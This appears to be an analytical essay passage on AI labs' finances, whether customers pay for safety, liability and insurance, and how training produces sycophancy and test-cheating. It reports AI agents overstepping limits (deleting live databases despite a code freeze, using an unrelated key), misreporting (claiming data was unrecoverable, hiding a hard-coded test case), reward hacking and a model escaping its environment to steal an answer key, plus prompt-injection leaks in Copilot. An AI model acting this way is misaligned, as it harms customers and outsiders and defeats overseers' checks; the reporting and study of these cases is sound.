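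Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Analysts who read the October prospectus counted $637 billion of computing commitments. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. On 10 November it raised the total to $900.9 billion, about $65 for every dollar that customers have promised to Anthropic. About half is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic owes a minimum payment even if it doesn't use the computers.

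About $213.8 billion of the total relates to contracts that allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic has a good commercial reason to sign long computing contracts. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Long contracts lower the price of each task, but they commit Anthropic to a bill it can't easily cut if sales disappoint.

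### What 30% less revenue would do

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.555 billion and operating costs of $10.581 billion, leaving an operating profit of $974 million. At the same costs, 8.4% less revenue would have eliminated that profit, and 30% less would have produced an operating loss of about $2.5 billion.

The table shows the same calculation for each quarter, in billions of dollars. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year figures gives the first-quarter result.

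| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Actual result | Result with 30% less revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 6.40 | −1.67 | −3.09 |
| Second | 11.56 | 10.58 | +0.97 | −2.49 |
| Third | 16.96 | 17.52 | −0.57 | −5.65 |

The third-quarter loss includes the expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made slightly more than in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

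Assuming unchanged costs is also harsh, because marketplace fees fall with sales and Anthropic could let some short-term contracts lapse. Computing and infrastructure cost it about $5.5 billion in the second quarter. If it could have cut that by 30% as well, the loss would have been about $0.8 billion instead of $2.5 billion. As Anthropic replaces short-term capacity with multi-year contracts, the loss it risks should move closer to $2.5 billion.

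### What it costs to delay a model

A delayed release would rarely cut revenue by 30%, because customers can keep using the existing models. The lab loses the growth the new model would have brought and any customers who switch to a competitor in the meantime.

Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion between late September and the end of October. If a single new model caused all of that increase, a generous assumption, each month of delay in releasing it would have cost roughly $0.8 billion in revenue. A three-month delay would have cost about $2.5 billion, as much as the second-quarter loss in the example above.

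Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover a $2.5 billion quarterly loss for 13 years. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

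Anthropic's finances look much tighter over several years. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until then, it would take in about $288 billion, which is over $160 billion too little even before salaries. Cancelling contracts would narrow the gap but leave Anthropic with less computing power than planned. So it can afford a delay of a few months for extra safety tests, but not several years without revenue growth.

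Anthropic's third quarter was a mild real-world test of what happens when a lab's models fall behind. Its revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames customers' dislike of several Opus models, the data-retention terms on Fable and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue even during a difficult period. One quarter is weak evidence, especially in such a fast-growing market, but it counts against any claim that a short delay would threaten the company's survival.

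A delay that barely reduces Anthropic's cash could still lower its share price, and with it the wealth of employees who hold shares. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the offering, Parekh (2026) calculated that a price of $78 a share valued Anthropic at about 17 times its run rate, and the final price was higher. Investors pay that much only if they expect a lot more growth.

### OpenAI's Codex and business plans

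How many customers a delay drives away depends on what competitors sell, and OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor for programmers. It released Codex as a command-line tool in April 2025 and as a cloud agent in May, and has since put more emphasis on a desktop app. For office work it sells ChatGPT Work, which competes with Cowork. OpenAI also has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has tested advertising in its free and Go plans. Consumer revenue probably makes OpenAI less dependent on programmers than Anthropic is, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much, because OpenAI may not list its shares until 2027 and they have no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

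OpenAI has competed hard on price. In the week ending 18 August, its small GPT-5.6 Luna model ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The ranking is a poor guide to revenue, since a cheap model can process far more tokens for less money. But Anthropic has faced some pressure on prices. It estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and it told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Many companies use both labs and move work to whichever currently has the better model, so a lab that delays a release for more testing can expect to lose some of that work within weeks.

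### How coding sales speed up AI research

AI researchers write a lot of code to prepare training data, run experiments and find out why training runs fail. An agent that gets better at repairing an insurer's software will usually get better at this work too. The lab spends revenue from the agent on more computing power, then uses the agent and the added computing power to build the next model, which sells better and speeds up research further.

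Mowshowitz sees this cycle as Anthropic's core business plan. In his account of the prospectus, Anthropic's goal is "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that sold customer-service chatbots would get much less research benefit from improving them.

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If programming takes 40% of the time in a research project, an agent that did all of it instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. To double the pace, agents would also have to take over some of the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Experiments also have to wait for chips, which labs need for serving paying customers too.

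Anthropic nevertheless thinks a doubling may come soon. Its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" at roughly twice the earlier pace. In its November amendments, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, based on its estimates for future models, though no current model had done so. It is considering policy changes in response, "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", as Nolan quotes from the filing.

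Anthropic's researchers use the coding models it sells, so delaying a release protects against some dangers better than others. If Anthropic holds back a model because criminals might misuse it, the delay protects the public from that misuse. The company loses revenue, but its researchers can still use the model to work faster. If the danger is that AI development moves too fast for people to check, holding back the product does little good. Anthropic would have to restrict its own use of the model, which could slow the development of every later model it hopes to sell. Customers are unlikely to press for that restriction, because they can't see how a lab uses its models internally and they benefit when better ones arrive sooner.

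## Failures that harm the customer, and when buyers pay for safety

If paying customers make AI products safer, the effect should be clearest after failures such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because the customer notices the loss and can demand a fix. Several failures since 2025 are publicly documented well enough to check who bore the loss, how fast the seller reacted and what it changed.

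### Two leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider steal company data by emailing an employee. Copilot could mistake text in the email for instructions and expose internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, potentially exposed everything Copilot could reach, including chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to attack.

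Aim told Microsoft about the flaw and held back its research until Microsoft had fixed it. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and had dealt with them by the time Aim published on 11 June. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was very slow for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Gruss benefits when companies worry about agents, but his explanation is fairly generous to Microsoft.

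Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Gruss agreed that there was no evidence of an attack. But customers were exposed for five months without knowing it, so they couldn't have pressed Microsoft to hurry. The pressure came from an outside company that had found the flaw and intended to publish it. Customers may well have had an indirect influence, if Microsoft cooperated because it feared for its reputation with buyers.

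The fix required no action from customers, and Microsoft said it was adding further defences. Gruss thinks the underlying problem remains. Today's agents process the user's instructions together with text from strangers, and he argues that a lasting solution needs either models that can tell the two apart or mandatory controls in the software around the model. Microsoft can build such controls itself, but it still depends largely on the labs for the models.

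A year later, Copilot Chat mishandled data that customers had tried to protect. Companies can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention (DLP) rules that forbid Copilot to process them, but Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders anyway, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The bug was discovered on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Microsoft had confirmed the problem by 20 February, when *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) described it. The incident weakens the case that customer demand will produce safety, because these customers wanted a protection, got it and configured it, but had no easy way to check that it worked.

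### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out over 12 days. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent deleted it despite a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

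Lemkin bore the loss, which in the end was mostly time and trust. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", and NDTV reported that he promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its restore function and started work on a mode that limits the agent to planning and discussion. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it works even when an agent ignores its instructions. Lemkin told Fortune that these were "good, important steps" but that tools like Replit's weren't yet ready for many commercial uses.

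This is fairly good evidence that a customer's complaint can make a product safer within days. But Lemkin runs a well-known community for software businesses and posted about the experiment as it happened. A customer without an audience might have waited much longer for an answer from the chief executive. Every change Masad announced was also to Replit's own software, and none required a lab to train its model differently.

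### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login details. To fix this, it used a digital key it had found in an unrelated file to delete some storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The storage turned out to hold the live database.

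The damage spread beyond PocketOS to rental firms, which lost reservations and new sign-ups. Some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car. Those drivers had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had contacted lawyers. He also rejected the excuse that he should have bought a better model, writing that "We were running the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Anthropic had not replied to Live Science's request for comment by publication.

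Railway recovered the data and changed its own service within days. In the company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway extended the 48 hours to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also admitted that the key gave far more access than the work required, and that Railway's design had made the broadest option the easiest to choose. The post promotes Railway's other tools for agents, but these admissions deserve some trust because they hurt the company.

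So the best-documented repairs came from a company that had neither built the agent nor trained the model. That may be a sensible division of labour, since a 48-hour undo protects against a careless agent, whichever lab's model it uses. But as far as the record goes, the customer's anger did little to change the model. Anthropic may have trained later models to be more careful with deletions, but the incident isn't evidence that it did.

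Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 failures like these, in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so it benefits from a high number. The count is also a poor guide to risk without the number of tasks that went well.

### What business buyers ask for

It is harder to establish what buyers ask for in advance, because much of the public testimony comes from companies that want to sell to them. Gruss told Goldman in June 2025 that "every Fortune 500 I know is terrified of getting agents to production". He didn't say how many he knew, and frightened companies are the most likely to hire Aim. Fear had not stopped at least half of the Fortune 500 from paying Anthropic by autumn 2026, though they may still keep agents away from their most important systems.

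Changes that a seller makes at its customers' request are better evidence. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice to administrators dated 19 February, announced one such change. Companies could already use DLP rules to keep Copilot away from labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but only if the files were stored in certain locations. Microsoft said that, in response to customer feedback, the rules would cover all storage locations, and it later scheduled the rollout to begin in mid-April. The notice came out a day before Underhill's article about the confidential emails, but it concerned files and did not connect the change to that bug.

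Sellers' advertising at least shows what they believe buyers want, and Anthropic and Microsoft both stress savings on the cost of a task. Buyers also care about reliability. Lemkin and Crane, two founders whose data disappeared, both complained of agents that ignored explicit instructions, and programmers complain about models that cheat on tests. Two founders aren't a representative sample of buyers, but it's unsurprising that they wanted agents to follow instructions.

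All of these demands concern the buyer's own business. A bank has much more reason to ask whether Copilot can leak its files than whether the model behind Copilot could help someone attack a hospital.

### How a lab can profit from preventing its customers' losses

When a coding agent deletes a database, the customer and its hosting company deal with the consequences, and the lab that trained the model may lose nothing directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) argues that the lab still has a reason to spend money on preventing such failures, because businesses will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses.

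The model has one lab and at least two firms that compete for the same consumers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the bad publicity or pays the fine. The game has four steps:

1. The lab decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates its access fee with the lab.
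3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until consumers buy all of it.

At every step the players maximise their own profit, taking earlier decisions as given and anticipating later ones. Their profits are:

*Lab's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − lab's safety spending*

*Firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident losses − access fee − firm's safety spending*

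Accident losses appear only in the firm's profit. They shrink as safety training grows, and Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

*c = a + b / s^β*

Here *a* is the cost that remains however much training the model gets, *b* is the size of the avoidable accident losses, and *s* is the total safety training behind the firm's version of the model. The exponent β sets how quickly training helps. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the avoidable losses. The total comes from two sources:

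*s = k + n^ρ*

The firm supplies *k* and the lab supplies *n*. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, a large amount of the lab's general training helps a given firm less than the same amount of training on the firm's own task. But the lab's training benefits every firm at once.

The fee connects the lab's profit to its customers' accidents. In the negotiation, each firm compares using the model with doing without it, and the lab's share of the difference depends on its bargaining power. A safer model increases the difference, so the lab can charge more.

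Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten insurers use a lab's model to answer policyholders' questions, and each expects to lose $1 million a year to wrong answers. For $3 million, the lab could train the model to halve those losses. Each insurer would gain $500,000, or $5 million for all ten. If the lab can bargain for 40% of that gain, it can raise its fees by $2 million in total. The lab would still lose $1 million on the training, so it doesn't train the model, although doing so would leave the lab and the insurers $2 million better off overall.

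The shortfall arises because the lab spends its money before it negotiates fees with the insurers, who can then bargain over the benefit without having to reimburse the lab's costs. The insurers would do better to pay for the training jointly in advance, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy concludes that the lab may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry.

With 20 insurers as customers, the extra fees would come to $4 million, more than the $3 million the training costs. The leading labs sell to thousands of businesses and can spread the cost of one improvement over all of them, so fixing failures that harm customers is more likely to be profitable.

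### Competition among the buyers

Competition pushes firms to spend more on safety. An insurer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its competitors. They lose much of what it gains, but the insurer considers only its own profit. Tsoy finds that firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

Tsoy's other benchmark is "market welfare", which adds the value that consumers get from the product to the profits of the firms and the lab. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to two illustrative markets. In both, the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, β is 1, and all other quantities stay the same. The figures are the total safety training behind each firm's model, scaled so that 100 is the amount a firm chooses when it has one competitor.

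| | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm chooses | 100 | 67 |
| Best for industry profit | 87 | 33 |
| Best for market welfare | 115 | 65 |

With two firms, competition raises safety above the level the industry would prefer but leaves it below the welfare benchmark, the level that is best when consumers are counted too. With ten, firms choose twice the level the industry would prefer and slightly more than the welfare benchmark. But each of the ten has a less safe model than each of the two, because more competition leaves each firm with fewer sales and less profit, so it gains less from reducing the cost of each sale. Tsoy's result does not show that more competition always produces safer products.

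The welfare benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, such as the harm to the traveller who follows the wrong legal advice. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that the best level of safety doesn't always rise. Training lowers firms' costs, so they sell more, and more sales mean more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If training can prevent most of the harm, its direct benefit outweighs the harm from extra sales, and the best level is higher.

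### When the lab's safety work replaces the customer's

In the same model, as long as firms do some safety training of their own, each aims for a fixed total of the lab's training plus its own. If the lab does more, the firms do less by the same amount, and the number of accidents stays the same. The lab can still charge for its work because it saves the firms the cost of doing it themselves. Accidents fall only when the lab does more than the total the firms would have wanted, at which point they have stopped adding any.

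How far this applies to coding agents depends on what customers can do for themselves. A small software company probably can't retrain a leading model, so it has little safety training to cut back. But it can limit an agent's access, keep backups and review changes, and it may do less of all three if it trusts the model more. Tsoy's analysis covers training rather than these precautions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

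In the model, a lab invests more in safety if it charges each firm a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the AI model than if it earns its profit on every token. A charge per token raises the firm's cost of serving each customer, so the firm loses some business to competitors as well as paying the fee. In the ten-firm market above, every $1 of per-token fees costs a firm about $1.23 in profit. Firms therefore resist these fees harder, and the lab's share of the gain falls from 40% to about 32%. In the insurers' example, the lab could collect about $1.6 million for the safer model instead of $2 million.

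Labs and software companies have been moving towards charging for usage, which by this argument slightly weakens their reason to invest. The effect is probably modest, because Tsoy's fixed fee isn't the same as a Copilot seat with credits included, and because where firms do their own safety training, the type of fee changes who does the training but not how much is done overall.

Several labs compete in the real market, and Tsoy argues that this mostly lowers their fees without changing how much they invest. The argument holds only if customers face some cost of switching between labs. Otherwise, labs would cut prices until none of them earned anything from serving customers, and a lab would keep no share of the gain as a reward for a safer model. Software that picks a model for each task brings the cost of switching close to zero. Tsoy also leaves out any race between labs to release first.

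### Harm that no buyer pays for

Suppose the lab in the insurers' example could spend $1 million to make its model useless to criminals, and that this would prevent $20 million of expected damage to hospitals. The insurers' losses would stay the same, so the lab could not raise its fees and would lose the $1 million. This holds for any number of insurers, any level of bargaining power and any type of fee, because the lab can only recover its spending from what the insurers gain, and here they gain nothing.

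This is the market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe, and Tsoy's equations show where it arises. In the model, safety is profitable only if it lowers a cost that some firm bears. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers ordinary errors that decline smoothly as training data grows. The model therefore supports the claim that customers pay labs to prevent harm to customers, but not the wider claim that customers make labs safe.

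PocketOS is an intermediate case. The rental firms were third parties to Cursor and Anthropic, but they were PocketOS's customers and could leave it. PocketOS could in turn leave Cursor, and Cursor could buy fewer Claude tokens. Some of the loss can reach Anthropic this way, but each company passes on only part of it, and a driver at the rental counter is several contracts away from the lab. A hospital that criminals attack is not in this chain of customers.

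Buyers' demands can even make outsiders less safe. If Mowshowitz is right that the data-retention terms on Claude Fable helped slow Anthropic's growth, customers were penalising the lab for a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

Labs do pay for some protections that no customer requested. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety policies that year. Staff convictions, fear of a scandal and the prospect of regulation could all explain this. But most of these measures were still voluntary, so a lab could usually drop them without breaking the law or losing sales.

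### Making labs liable, and making them insure

Liability is meant to correct the market failure by making the company that could have prevented the harm pay for it. If the lab had to compensate the hospitals, spending $1 million on prevention would save it $20 million. But the hospitals would first have to show whose model the criminals used and that it made a difference. Even PocketOS, which knew exactly what had happened, had to consider whether Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or some other company might be liable.

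The effect of liability also depends on whether anyone was already paying for the harm. Tsoy finds that if the law only transfers existing losses from the firms to the lab, the lab raises its fees to cover them and safety investment doesn't change. Liability for harm that nobody was paying for encourages investment by making prevention more valuable. But it also discourages investment by making the whole business less profitable, and this effect can be the larger one if training prevents little of the harm. Minimum safety standards also raise investment in the model, but very strict ones can lead firms to give up AI or drive the lab out of the market.

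Liability has a more basic weakness for catastrophes, because nobody can collect more than the company owns. Suppose a lab has $200 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the lab can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the full damages.

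Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance as a partial solution in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* An insurer that must pay for a lab's disasters wants to prevent them. It can charge careless labs more, inspect their work, refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards, and fund safety research that benefits all its clients. Trout expects insurance to have the most potential for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where Tsoy's mechanism stops working. He expects it to achieve much less for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's buyer, because buyers already put pressure on the seller in those cases.

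Trout sees further reasons why labs left to themselves would take too little care. They are racing for market share, and competitors can copy one lab's safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one lab would also damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged that of nuclear power, so the careless lab would bear only part of the harm. Young companies with confident founders also tend to underestimate rare dangers.

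Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate requiring a few major labs to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. They would all use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the labs it insures. Each lab would then help pay for the others' disasters, which gives it a reason to insist that they take care. Trout would forbid a lab from setting up its own insurance subsidiary, since it would then be insuring itself.

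Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. A mandate improves safety only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. As Trout acknowledges, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases where it failed to do so. Some insurers charged too little in order to win customers, and some encouraged clients to complete checklists or hide information instead of reducing danger. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut, but it would also face less pressure to do the job well.

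Premiums are also hard to set because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, whereas car insurers can learn from millions of accidents. Critics also worry about the insurance industry's lobbying, and fear that legislators would treat a mandate as a substitute for safety rules that apply before a model's release. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from wider use of AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

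Even a well-run mutual could not pay for everything. If five labs with $200 billion each pledged half of their assets, the fund would hold $500 billion, enough to cover half of a $1 trillion disaster. The case for a mandate would then depend mainly on the accidents that the insurer's inspections prevented, which are much harder to count than the claims it paid.

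## Training on what customers reward: flattery and cheating on tests

Labs can learn from customers' complaints about obvious failures, such as a deleted database, but they also learn from smaller reactions, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. They use some of these reactions to train their models. In April 2025, training on such clicks helped turn an OpenAI model into a flatterer. A month later, Anthropic released coding models that cheated less than an earlier one that had annoyed programmers, though it's harder to tell how much the programmers' reactions contributed to the change.

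### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The trouble began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score is a weighted combination of several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

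Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. With invented numbers, the existing signals score honest criticism at 0.7 and flattery at 0.5, while users' ratings score honest criticism at 0.5 and flattery at 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, honest criticism scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, flattery scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62. Flattery comes out ahead once the ratings' weight passes one-third, even if nobody at the lab wants a flattering model.

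OpenAI did not publish the real weights of its reward signals. It believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with usage and side-by-side preferences. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks would be expected to do well, so the test was poorly suited to revealing this fault.

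Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a model would help malicious users.

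OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Over the weekend it monitored usage and user feedback. The feedback helped OpenAI notice the problem, though user feedback had also helped cause it. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

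In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found that account "relatively thin", but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good report on a service outage. The longer account is fairly trustworthy because OpenAI admits there that it launched the model despite its own testers' doubts. It is strong evidence that OpenAI trained for users' approval and based its decision to launch on that approval. The link to revenue is more indirect. Neither account mentions money, though people who like a chatbot are presumably more likely to keep paying for it.

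OpenAI promised to change its launch rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The promise about blocking releases could cost OpenAI the most, since it allows a few testers to hold up a version that users prefer, though OpenAI still decides when their doubts are serious enough to do so.

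### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Coding models have a fault similar to flattery, in that they can write code to pass the tests rather than to do the task. Suppose the insurer from the Copilot example gives drivers a 5% discount for each year without a claim, up to 25%. A programmer asks an agent to write the calculation and supplies two tests: one year should give 5%, and three years should give 15%. An honest solution multiplies the number of years by 5 and caps the result at 25, while a cheating one returns 5 for one year, 15 for three years, and 0 for any other number.

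Both solutions pass the tests, but the second gives no discount to a driver with two clean years. Programmers call the second approach *hard-coding*. An agent can also cheat by changing the tests or by copying a finished solution it finds on the computer. All three are forms of reward hacking.

Labs train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests, so the two discount calculators would earn the same reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents cheated by retrieving the solution to a software problem in only 4.32% of the runs it analysed, but those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, well above the baseline. Training on test results alone would make such retrieval more common.

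Flattery works in much the same way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes models that exploit raters' quirks to look better without improving their answers. But a programmer who runs the discount calculator on real customers will find the fault fairly soon, while someone told that their weak business plan is brilliant may have no complaint until the business fails.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

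Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and some programmers soon found it hard to work with. In *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one programmer called controlling it "an exercise in frustration" and went back to Claude 3.5 after a day. Another complained that it guessed how code worked even though it had tools to check. Elsewhere, a programmer described Claude Code repeatedly hard-coding the right outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 instead of writing a general function. These are anecdotes from users frustrated enough to post, but Anthropic's own measurements support the complaint about hard-coding.

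In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Introducing Claude 4* advertised both as 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. According to the models' system card, Anthropic measured cheating by giving the models difficult coding problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had tended to cheat. It judged the results with a classifier (software trained to spot cheating) and with tests that the models couldn't see. It also invented tasks for Claude Code that were impossible to complete honestly, for instance because one of the tests contained a mistake. The table shows how often each model cheated.

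| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult problems, judged by classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Difficult problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a request not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

The last two rows matter most to a customer. Asking Sonnet 3.7 not to hard-code answers made no difference, but it worked fairly well on the newer models. Without that request, the newer models still cheated on half of the impossible tasks. In one example, Opus 4 wrote that its code passed all the tests, and mentioned only in a closing note that it had added a special case for a test that looked wrong.

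Anthropic reported that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. It later corrected Opus 4's figure in the last row from 5% to 19%. With the corrected rates and two further measures from training, which also fell, the average reduction is 69% for Sonnet 4 but only about 61% for Opus 4, so the 67% probably predates the correction. Alex Albert of Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the reduction was about 80%, which fits only some of the measures. Hard-coding did fall, but the size of the drop varies a lot between tests.

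To achieve this, Anthropic monitored training more closely, removed loopholes from the training tasks and reduced the reward for cheating. It also trained human reviewers to recognise cheating and ran the new tests throughout training as an early warning.

It is unclear how much of this was due to customers. Anthropic had noticed the hard-coding in its own evaluations of Sonnet 3.7, so it might have fixed the problem anyway. The programmer who went back to Claude 3.5 was still using an Anthropic model, so that complaint may have cost Anthropic little or nothing. But Anthropic advertised the reduction, so it evidently expected buyers to care. The episode is reasonable evidence that customers' interests and Anthropic's aligned here, and weaker evidence that lost sales forced the change.

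### Whether cheating on code spreads

A model that learns from coding tasks that cheating works may also behave worse elsewhere. If so, pressure from programmers to stop the cheating would also protect many other people.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether learning to cheat on coding tests causes other misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding answers that changed, skipped or hard-coded the tests, and compared it with a version that hadn't learned to cheat. They made a similar comparison with a small reasoning model trained on programming tasks. They concluded that learning to cheat did cause some other misaligned behaviour. They also tested both models specifically for deception.

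*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment closer to how labs actually train models. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it also broke out of its closed environment and attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

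The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They also chose exploitable tasks on purpose, and they present the experiment as a plausible picture of what might have happened without Anthropic's work to prevent cheating. The result is still worrying for a buyer because, as Qi and colleagues warn, ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal a problem that appeared only when there was a score to win.

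They tentatively suggest that cheating in training contributed to several recent incidents in which models attacked systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic (2026) raised its estimate of the risk from its models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", partly because of such incidents.

### Cheating by the models of 2026

Cheating was already becoming more sophisticated in mid-2025, when METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, described models that altered the scoring code or got hold of an existing solution (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).
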